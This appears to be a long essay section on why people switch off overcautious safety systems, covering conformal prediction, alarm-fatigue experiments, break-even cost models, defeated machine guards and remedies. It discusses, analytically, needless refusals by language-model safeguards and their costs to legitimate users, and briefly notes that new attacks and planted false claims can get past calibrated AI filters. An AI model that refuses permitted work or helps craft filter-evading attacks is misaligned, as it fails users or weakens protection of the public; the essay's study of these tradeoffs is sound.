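Coverage is an average over all cases, so the failures may all affect the same people. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the regions always contain the truth for group A and never for group B, coverage is still 90%. In the earlier pedestrian example, 1% were children or people in a hurry, so a robot with 99% coverage could fail for every one of them.

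Syed and Yasaei found a milder case of this. About 6% of the alarms they evaluated came without a usable pulse or blood pressure signal. Of the alarms the filter suppressed in this group, 7.5% were genuine, compared with 2.9% when all the signals were present. The filter met the 5% limit overall but exceeded it for this group in two of three sets of runs.

Designers can calibrate each group separately, but they must know in advance which groups matter and have data for each one, with at least 99 cases per group for a 1% failure rate. For language models, *Conformal Policy Control* describes a method by Cherian and colleagues that extends claim filtering to different kinds of prompts. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) warns that validity on average does not guarantee reliable results for subgroups.

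Ideally, a region would have 95% coverage in every individual situation, but Angelopoulos and Bates note that this is impossible in general. However much data a designer collects, some situations may be too rare to appear in it, and errors in those situations could be any size. Without further assumptions, only an unlimited region is certain to be large enough.

### When the future differs from the past

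The proof fails if new cases are not exchangeable with the old ones. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) shows that coverage of at least 1−δ−η can still be guaranteed, where η allows for the departure from exchangeability. If η is 3%, a 95% target guarantees only 92% coverage.

The robot itself can cause this difference. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot doesn't affect how pedestrians walk, but the cafeteria trials relied on people making room for it. People may also react differently to a fast robot than to a slow one, so errors recorded around the slow one may be a poor guide. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) works out how much a planned change in the robot's behaviour could alter people's behaviour, and adjusts the conformal result to allow for it. Large allowances can make the regions too conservative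 again, according to *When Environments Shift*, which uses artificially generated data to reduce the allowances.

Attackers are harder to allow for because they look for cases that the system gets wrong. Chen and colleagues imitated misleading content by replacing between 10% and 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The share of filtered answers without errors fell well below the target. Including false claims in the calibration data could bring the share back to the target, but it left many more answers blank. Even without planted claims, a filter could miss its target if the researchers calibrated it on another model's answers.

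A filter for dangerous requests would have the same weakness. If a developer calibrates it on last month's attacks, the guarantee won't cover a new attack designed to get past the filter.

### Correcting the caution after each result

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, doesn't assume that the future resembles the past. It adjusts the region after every prediction. Let a be the failure rate used to draw the current region. The next value is:

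a + γ(δ − m)

Here m is 1 if the region missed the true outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With δ at 5% and γ at 0.01, each miss lowers a by 0.95 percentage points, which enlarges the region, and each success raises a by 0.05 points. One miss therefore cancels out 19 successes, so a ends where it started when one prediction in 20 misses, a 5% failure rate. If a starts at 5%, six misses in a row push it below zero. The region then becomes unlimited, and a robot would have to stop.

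The guarantee concerns the long-run share of misses. After T predictions, this share differs from δ by at most about 1/(γT), even if an adversary chooses the data. With γ at 0.01, that is about 10 percentage points after 1,000 predictions and 1 point after 10,000. The tradeoff is that the guarantee gives no probability of a miss at any particular moment, so the misses could cluster when the crowd is densest.

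*CoCoNav* (2026) uses a similar method for robots in crowds. It sets a separate region for each future time step and responds to both the latest error and the accumulated errors. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* also describes recalculating the threshold during operation. These adjustments require knowing how wrong each prediction was. *SCORE* notes that this information isn't available to an aircraft passing through a space once. A language model would need someone to check its answers.

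Conformal decision theory adjusts the robot's caution directly, for example the distance it keeps from people, without using a prediction region. After each step, the robot becomes more cautious if its decision caused too much harm, for example by taking it too close to someone, and less cautious otherwise. The long-run average harm then stays close to or below a chosen limit. This avoids some needless caution, because a wrong prediction about someone walking away from the robot doesn't make the robot more cautious.

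The method works only if the most cautious setting is safe, at least after a few steps. Stopping is usually safe for a small indoor robot, but a robotaxi that stops in the road can block an ambulance. A long-run average is also much better suited to harms people can recover from, such as an uncomfortably close pass, than to fatal crashes.

### Do operators keep these systems switched on?

*Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) argues that reliable measures of uncertainty can reduce disuse by helping people know when to trust a system. This is plausible, but operators notice how often a system interrupts them more readily than whether its coverage is correct. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that researchers don't yet deeply understand how conformal prediction helps people make decisions. No study seems to have compared how often operators switch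 off similar systems with and without the conformal step.

The closest evidence comes from an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, which introduced the alert, lists high false-alarm rates as one of three main barriers to adopting such systems. The alert therefore uses conformal prediction to detect patients who are too unlike those in its training data, and labels them "indeterminate" instead of issuing a warning. Its developers had previously reported that this cut false alarms by 75%.

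*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) followed the alert for five months in two emergency departments in San Diego. The alert produced about 235 warnings a month, or 1.65 per nurse. One occupied intensive care bed at UCSF produced about 235 audible alarms in roughly 30 hours. The nurses closed only 5.9% of the warnings without acknowledging them, and their responses stayed consistent throughout. In more than half of cases, they said they would notify a doctor immediately. About 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% the researchers expected without the alert, although the fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals.

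These nurses clearly did not ignore the alert, but the conformal step may not be the reason. Nurses might respond to any warning they see less than twice a month, and five months may be too short for fatigue to develop. Boussina and colleagues also had no comparison group from the same period. A trial could randomly assign some departments a version without the "indeterminate" label and compare how often nurses dismissed each version.

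## When people switch a cautious system off

The nurses in the San Diego sepsis study kept responding to an alert that each of them saw less than twice a month. They may have done so because the alert was rare, accurate or easy to deal with. The other cases are just as hard to interpret, since the systems differ in many ways. Comparing the systems can suggest which differences matter, and laboratory experiments have tested some of them separately.

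### Comparing the cases

| System | Unneeded interventions | Cost of each | How to switch it off | Substitute | Who bears the harm | Who cut it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane and speed warnings | Often several a trip | Brief annoyance | Button or menu | Driver's attention | Driver and others on the road | Drivers |
| Automatic emergency braking | Rare | Possible rear-end crash | Often impossible | Driver's own braking | Driver and others on the road | Few drivers |
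| Hard braking in Uber's test cars | Unknown | Possible rear-end crash | Change the software | Human operator | Mostly people outside the car | Developer |
| Hospital heart monitors | 89% of checked alarms false | Walk to the bedside | Mute, volume or limits | Nurses' own checks | Patient | Nurses and hospitals |
| Terrain warning at Guam | Unknown | Radio call | Change the software | Controllers and crew | People on board | FAA |
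| TCAS II | Over 80% of advisories came in normal operations | Sudden climb or descent | Pilot can ignore it | Pilot's own view | People in both aircraft | Some pilots |
| Language-model safeguards | Share of blocks unknown | Lost or weaker answer | User can't | Another model | Mostly the public | Users, by changing models |
| Robotaxi checks at dark traffic lights | Unknown | Blocked road | Change the software | Car's own judgement | Passengers and others on the road | Developer |

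The second column is mostly guesswork, because only the UCSF researchers checked alarms one by one and refusal benchmarks don't measure everyday use. We therefore can't conclude from these cases that people are more likely to stop using a system when a larger share of its alarms are false. The cases fit better with the idea that people react to the total burden, which is the number of interruptions multiplied by how disruptive each one is. A false emergency stop is much worse than a false lane warning, but it happens to drivers far less often.

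How a system can be switched off affects who does it and how much protection is lost. A driver who presses a button removes the protection from one car. If the system can only be switched off by changing software or policy, an employer or developer decides for everyone, as the FAA did at Guam. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) gives another example, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where the general safety alarm was switched off so that false alarms wouldn't wake the crew at night. A gas blowout killed 11 workers there in 2010, and the silent alarm may have added to the death toll.

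People may think it is safe to cut a system back when they have a substitute, even a poor one. Uber's substitute was an operator who was watching television, and Guam's was a controller who had stopped monitoring the flight. Users of language models have the best substitutes, because another chatbot may do the same job within seconds.

Researchers also measured disuse in different ways across these cases. A doctor who dismisses a useless alert is behaving sensibly, so a high dismissal rate doesn't prove that doctors have stopped paying attention. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of electronic alerts for doctors and found that only one defined how to measure alert fatigue. They recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. None of the field studies of cars,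 monitors or chatbots described so far used that measure.

### Experiments on false alarms

Parasuraman and Riley concluded that trust, workload and risk all influence whether people use automation, but that large differences between individuals make its use hard to predict. Experiments on alarms have still found some regular patterns.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted 138 students with alarms during a demanding task. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of real alarms, so they answered about half of the alarms when half were real. The other 10% answered all of the alarms or none.

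Matching the share of alarms answered to the share that are real works badly when people can't tell which ones are real. If 25 out of 100 alarms are real and a student answers 25 at random, the student will catch about six dangers and miss about 19. Someone should answer every alarm if they care mainly about the dangers, or none if they care mainly about the other task.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006; journal version 2007), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms do more damage than misses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge for failures, which occurred in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 safe trials. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.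 Both imperfect alarms were right in 60% of trials.

| Alarm | Average time to report a failure | Accuracy in detecting failures (d′, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

The students with many false alarms did worse than those with no alarm. They usually agreed with real alarms but responded slowly, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also steered worse while the alarm was silent, although this alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge. The alarm that missed failures hurt performance less, and students responded quickly when it sounded.

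The comparison isn't entirely fair, because one group heard 72 alarms and the other only eight. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that the interruptions themselves may explain some of the harm. Failures were also far more common in the study than emergencies are in real life.

Other experiments suggest, by contrast, that misses can matter more than false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that an alert with four false alarms for every miss improved performance, while alerts that mostly missed dangers harmed it. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey, lowering the share of real alarms from 90% to 70% made people about 25% less likely to follow an alarm without checking. A much smaller drop in the share of correct silences, from 98% to 93%, had the same effect on how often people trusted a silence.

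*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes that experiment and combines data from 22 studies in which people did two tasks at once, one of them with an automated aid. People followed alarms without checking more often when more of the alarms were real, and they trusted the aid's silence more when it was more often correct. The two effects did not differ significantly in strength, so the claim that false alarms are always worse than misses is too strong.

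### When an alarm is worth checking

People often have a third option besides obeying an alarm and ignoring it, which is to look for themselves. Schuler sets out a rule for choosing among the three, assuming that a check always reveals the truth. Let k be the cost of checking, M the difference between catching and missing a real danger, and F the difference between ignoring a false alarm and acting on it. Then it is best to:

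- ignore the alarm if its positive predictive value is below k/M
- check if it is between k/M and 1 − k/F
- act at once if it is above 1 − k/F

Suppose checking an alarm takes a nurse one minute, missing an emergency is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes, and treating a patient needlessly is as bad as losing 10. The nurse should then check any alarm with between a 0.1% and a 90% chance of being real, which includes an alarm that is wrong 99% of the time.

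Checking every alarm can leave nurses too little time for other care, even if each check is worthwhile on its own. At UCSF's rate of 187 audible alarms per bed per day, a nurse with two patients would spend about three hours of a 12-hour shift on one-minute checks.

In Schuler's experiment with 125 students, their behaviour moved towards the best strategy as they gained experience. The students learned the outcome after every trial, whereas a driver who ignores a lane warning rarely finds out whether it mattered.

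### The disputed 70% threshold

In a 2007 review, Wickens and Dixon suggested that an aid is worse than none if it is right less than about 70% of the time. They scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether people did significantly better or worse with the aid than without it, then fitted a line to the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

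Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, re-examined the question for the FAA, which was considering showing predicted aircraft conflicts to more controllers. They measured the size of each effect and dropped studies that lacked a suitable comparison. They estimated that the threshold for harm was 65% reliability, with a confidence interval from 39% to 72%. Only two of their 12 studies found any harm. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and without them the data would show no threshold.

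The threshold is also hard to apply to rare dangers because it counts every time the system correctly stays silent as a success. In the earlier base-rate example, a warning that caught 99.9% of dangers and reacted to 1% of harmless situations was right 99% of the time, although only 1 alarm in 100 was real. Rein and colleagues had this problem with the FAA's own software, which met the 65% threshold when they counted all the correct silences and failed when they counted none.

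Researchers found no reliable link between how much an aid helps and its positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are real. In one visual search experiment, an aid helped considerably even though that share was only 23%. A searcher has to look at the screen anyway, so a false alert adds little work.

Schuler also found a threshold near 70%, but for whether people check alarms before following them. When more than about 70% of alarms were real, people tended to follow them without checking, and below that they tended to check. This doesn't mean that a system does harm if fewer than 70% of its alarms are real. The data on checking came from only three publications.

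Newer experiments support a weaker conclusion. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, by Bartlett and McCarley, found that aids that were 85% and 96% reliable helped people tell signals from noise, while one that was 60% reliable did not. But when McCarley (2020) gave people a fairly accurate aid that displayed its confidence level, they used its advice much less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's, so high accuracy alone evidently doesn't prevent disuse.

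### A break-even model

Whether an alarm is worth having depends on its costs as well as its accuracy. Let c be the cost of each alarm in time and annoyance, and L the loss that responding to a real one prevents. With base rate p, detection rate h and false-alarm rate f, the average value of the alarm in each situation is:

phL − c(ph + (1 − p)f)

The first part is the loss prevented, and the second is the cost of all alarms, real and false. This is a rearranged version of the formula that Ugarov and colleagues use for someone who would take no precaution without a warning. The value is positive when:

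positive predictive value > c/L

If L is a million times c, an alarm can be worthwhile even when only one in 900,000 is real.

In an illustrative example, a driver gets ten alerts a day and would pay 5 cents to avoid each one. Leaving the system on has a 0.1% chance per year of preventing a crash. The crash would cost society $500,000, of which the driver would bear $50,000.

| | Driver | Society, including the driver |
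|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of alerts | about $180 | about $180 |
| Yearly benefit | $50 | $500 |
| Balance | about −$130 | about +$320 |
| Most alerts a day worth accepting | 2.7 | 27 |

The driver does better by switching the system off, even though society loses. An insurance discount of a little over $130 a year would make the system worth leaving on, provided the insurer could check that the driver left it on. Cutting the alerts to two a day would also work, because they would then cost the driver about $37. Even if the quieter system prevented a fifth fewer crashes, the driver's benefit would be $40, still more than the cost of the alerts.

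Security researcher Cormac Herley made a similar argument about computer users who ignore advice on passwords and warnings in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). He calls this entirely rational, because the effort of following the advice far outweighs the direct losses it might prevent. The driver's decision is rational in the same sense, but most of the harm from it falls on other people. The benefits of the advice Herley discusses are largely speculative, so ignoring it may do society little harm.

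People don't make these calculations very accurately. Ugarov and colleagues offered to sell 207 people warnings about a possible $20 loss, which they could prevent by paying $5. Under the break-even rule, a warning is worth acting on if more than 25% of such warnings are real. People overpaid for poor warnings and underpaid for good ones. They also gave too little weight to the cost of false alarms when the danger was unlikely. Buyers may therefore accept an overcautious system and learn how much trouble its false alarms cause only after they start using it.

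The model is most useful for showing which assumptions matter. At 1 cent per alert, the same driver would leave the system on. Nobody has measured the real figure, and it probably varies a lot between drivers.

### Delivered protection

The protection a system delivers is roughly its effectiveness when on multiplied by the share of people who leave it on. Suppose a strict lane system would prevent 30% of the relevant crashes and a gentler one 20%. The effectiveness figures are made up, but the shares come from the American dealership counts of 2016 and 2024:

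- strict system: 30% × 51% = 15.3%
- gentler system: 20% × 87% = 17.4%

The gentler system prevents slightly more crashes. The strict one would prevent as many if 58% of drivers left it on, so a fairly small error in either estimate could reverse the result.

The multiplication also assumes that drivers who switch the system off are as safe as the rest. If they are twice as likely to crash, the strict system covers only 34% of the total crash risk and prevents about 10% of crashes, while the gentler one covers 77% and prevents about 15%. Keeping risky drivers on the system therefore prevents more crashes than their share of all drivers would imply.

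Crash studies that include drivers who turned the system off already reflect disuse, so multiplying their results by the share of systems left on would count disuse twice. For warnings, the calculation must also include the share of drivers who still respond to them, which a dealership count doesn't measure.

### Machine guards as a test

Factory machines help test why people stop using safety systems, because their guards rarely give false alarms. A guard may be a fence, a cover, a light beam that detects a person, or a door that stops the machine when opened. When the door stops the machine, it is working as intended. Workers would therefore seldom defeat guards if false alarms were the main cause of disuse, but would defeat the guards that get in the way most if the total burden mattered more.

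Germany's accident insurers published the first large study of the problem, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006). The study combined the opinions of about 1,000 workplace safety experts with a detailed examination of about 200 machines, and found that people had bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines.

The insurers repeated the survey between 2020 and 2022 and extended it to other industries. DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* reports the answers of 839 people, most of them safety specialists. On average, they estimated that people defeat guards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because the first counted devices in a single industry and the second counted machines in many. But 57% of respondents thought the practice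 had declined over the previous ten years, and 19% thought it had increased.

The survey responses fit the burden explanation. When asked which tasks most often lead people to defeat guards, 63% of respondents named finding and fixing faults, about half named setting up the machine, and about half named repairs (respondents could name more than one). These jobs often require someone to watch a moving part closely, which a closed guard can prevent. About 45% said that people often or constantly defeat movable guards such as doors, compared with 15% for light beams and similar devices, which interfere less with the work. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, likewise attributes most cases to flaws in the machine's safety design that make operation difficult or impossible.

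The survey also shows that the employer often shares responsibility. Half the respondents knew of a case where a supervisor was aware that a guard had been defeated, and 21% knew of one where the manufacturer's own staff had defeated the guard. Employers gain from faster production, but workers suffer most of the injuries. These can include colleagues who don't know that a guard has been permanently defeated. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to defeated guards.

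These percentages are estimates by people who volunteered for a survey advertised at trade fairs and on social media, so they may be quite inaccurate. Still, the differences between tasks and types of guard are large, and they support the idea that a correct intervention can lead people to stop using a safety system if it blocks necessary work.

Under ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on guards, the designer lists the tasks people must do in each operating mode, including cleaning, setting up and fixing faults. The designer then checks whether each task can be done with the guard working and whether defeating the guard would make it faster, easier or more precise. If people would have an incentive to defeat the guard, the designer should first remove that incentive, for example by adding a mode in which the machine moves slowly while the operator holds down a control. The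 designer considers measures that make the guard harder to defeat after that.

Other designers could use the same method. An AI company that had listed what a security team does after a break-in would have found that reading real attack commands was essential. It could then have tested whether its safeguards allowed this before Hugging Face needed to do it.

### Choosing between remedies

Each remedy changes a different part of the driver's calculation. Better discrimination reduces needless alerts without missing more dangers, so it benefits both the driver and society. Examples are Uber's improved predictions and heart monitors that use all the ECG leads. Better discrimination should usually be the first choice, but it can take months, and sometimes the necessary information doesn't exist, as with the purpose behind an ambiguous request.

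Graded responses make each interruption less disruptive. If a gentle light replaced most of the sounds and lowered the average cost of an alert from 5 cents to 1 cent, ten alerts a day would cost the driver about $37 a year instead of about $180. Anthropic's fallback to an older model works the same way. But people can overlook a gentle warning, so grading suits dangers that develop slowly enough for a second, stronger warning.

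Making a system harder to switch off keeps its benefit to society, but the driver still bears the loss. This can work when the system acts by itself, as emergency brakes and machine guards do. It works less well for warnings, which people can still ignore. In the German survey, 72% of respondents thought intelligent guards were especially effective at stopping people from defeating guards, compared with 54% for guards that are harder to defeat. Intelligent guards include cameras that can tell a person from a machine, and controls that detect when someone has defeated a guard. A clear commitment from management came second, at 67%.

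Training can help people who misunderstand an alarm, but the evidence is mixed. In the first of two experiments by Bliss and Chancey (2014), 80 students responded faster and more appropriately to alarms after training. In the second, 56 students practised judging the time between a sensor's activity and its alarm, but the type of practice made no difference, and they went by the system's advertised reliability instead.

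Telling people how often an alarm is right may therefore be more useful than general training, especially if the figures are easy to understand. Schuler cites a study of 48 doctors who were asked to work out how likely a disease was after a positive test. They got it right in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts of patients. But training can't fix a useless alarm, and people who understand such an alarm better may have more reason to ignore it.

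Verified exemptions let people such as virologists and machine fitters do legitimate work that looks dangerous, while everyone else keeps the stricter protection. In a factory, a machine mode reserved for trained staff serves the same purpose as Anthropic's verification programmes. The organisation should limit how long an exemption lasts, or people may start using it for everyday work.

Probabilistic limits can remove excess caution, but they don't improve the detector, and limiting only missed dangers can still leave thousands of false alarms. Designers who want people to keep a system on should also limit how often it interrupts them. If the system can't meet both limits, the designers will know before release that they need a better detector.

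These remedies work best together, and their order matters. Making a system harder to switch off before reducing its burden hides the problem, because a larger share of people leave it on but still have the same reasons to avoid it.

### When strictness is worth the disuse

Some systems should stay strict even if many people dislike them. The case for strictness is strongest when the harm is severe and irreversible, the system acts without anyone's cooperation, and it seldom interrupts normal work. A guard on a powerful press meets these conditions if operators have a safe way to set up the machine. Emergency braking meets them if false activations are as rare as drivers' behaviour suggests. A hospital's alarm for a stopped heart relies on a nurse to respond, but it should also stay on, apart from a temporary mute.

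Misuse of AI differs from the other cases because the safeguards mainly protect the public from a few attackers. A driver who switches off a lane warning loses its protection, but when a legitimate biologist leaves a strict chatbot, the public remains just as well protected from attackers, although society may lose useful research. How well the safeguards protect the public depends on how many attackers can get equally good help elsewhere. Strict safeguards on advanced abilities that few other systems offer can therefore be justified even if they drive away many honest users.

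The break-even rule shows why people disagree so sharply about this. Suppose a needless refusal costs a user $10 and a biological attack would cost $10 billion. Refusing would break even if it prevented one attack per billion refusals. If nine in ten attackers could get the same help elsewhere, one in 100 million refusals would have to come from an attacker who would succeed with the model's help. Nobody can measure a probability that small, and a large enough guess about the damage could justify refusing almost anything. Developers who rely on this argument need evidence that their model gives attackers help they can't get elsewhere, and should update that evidence as other models improve.
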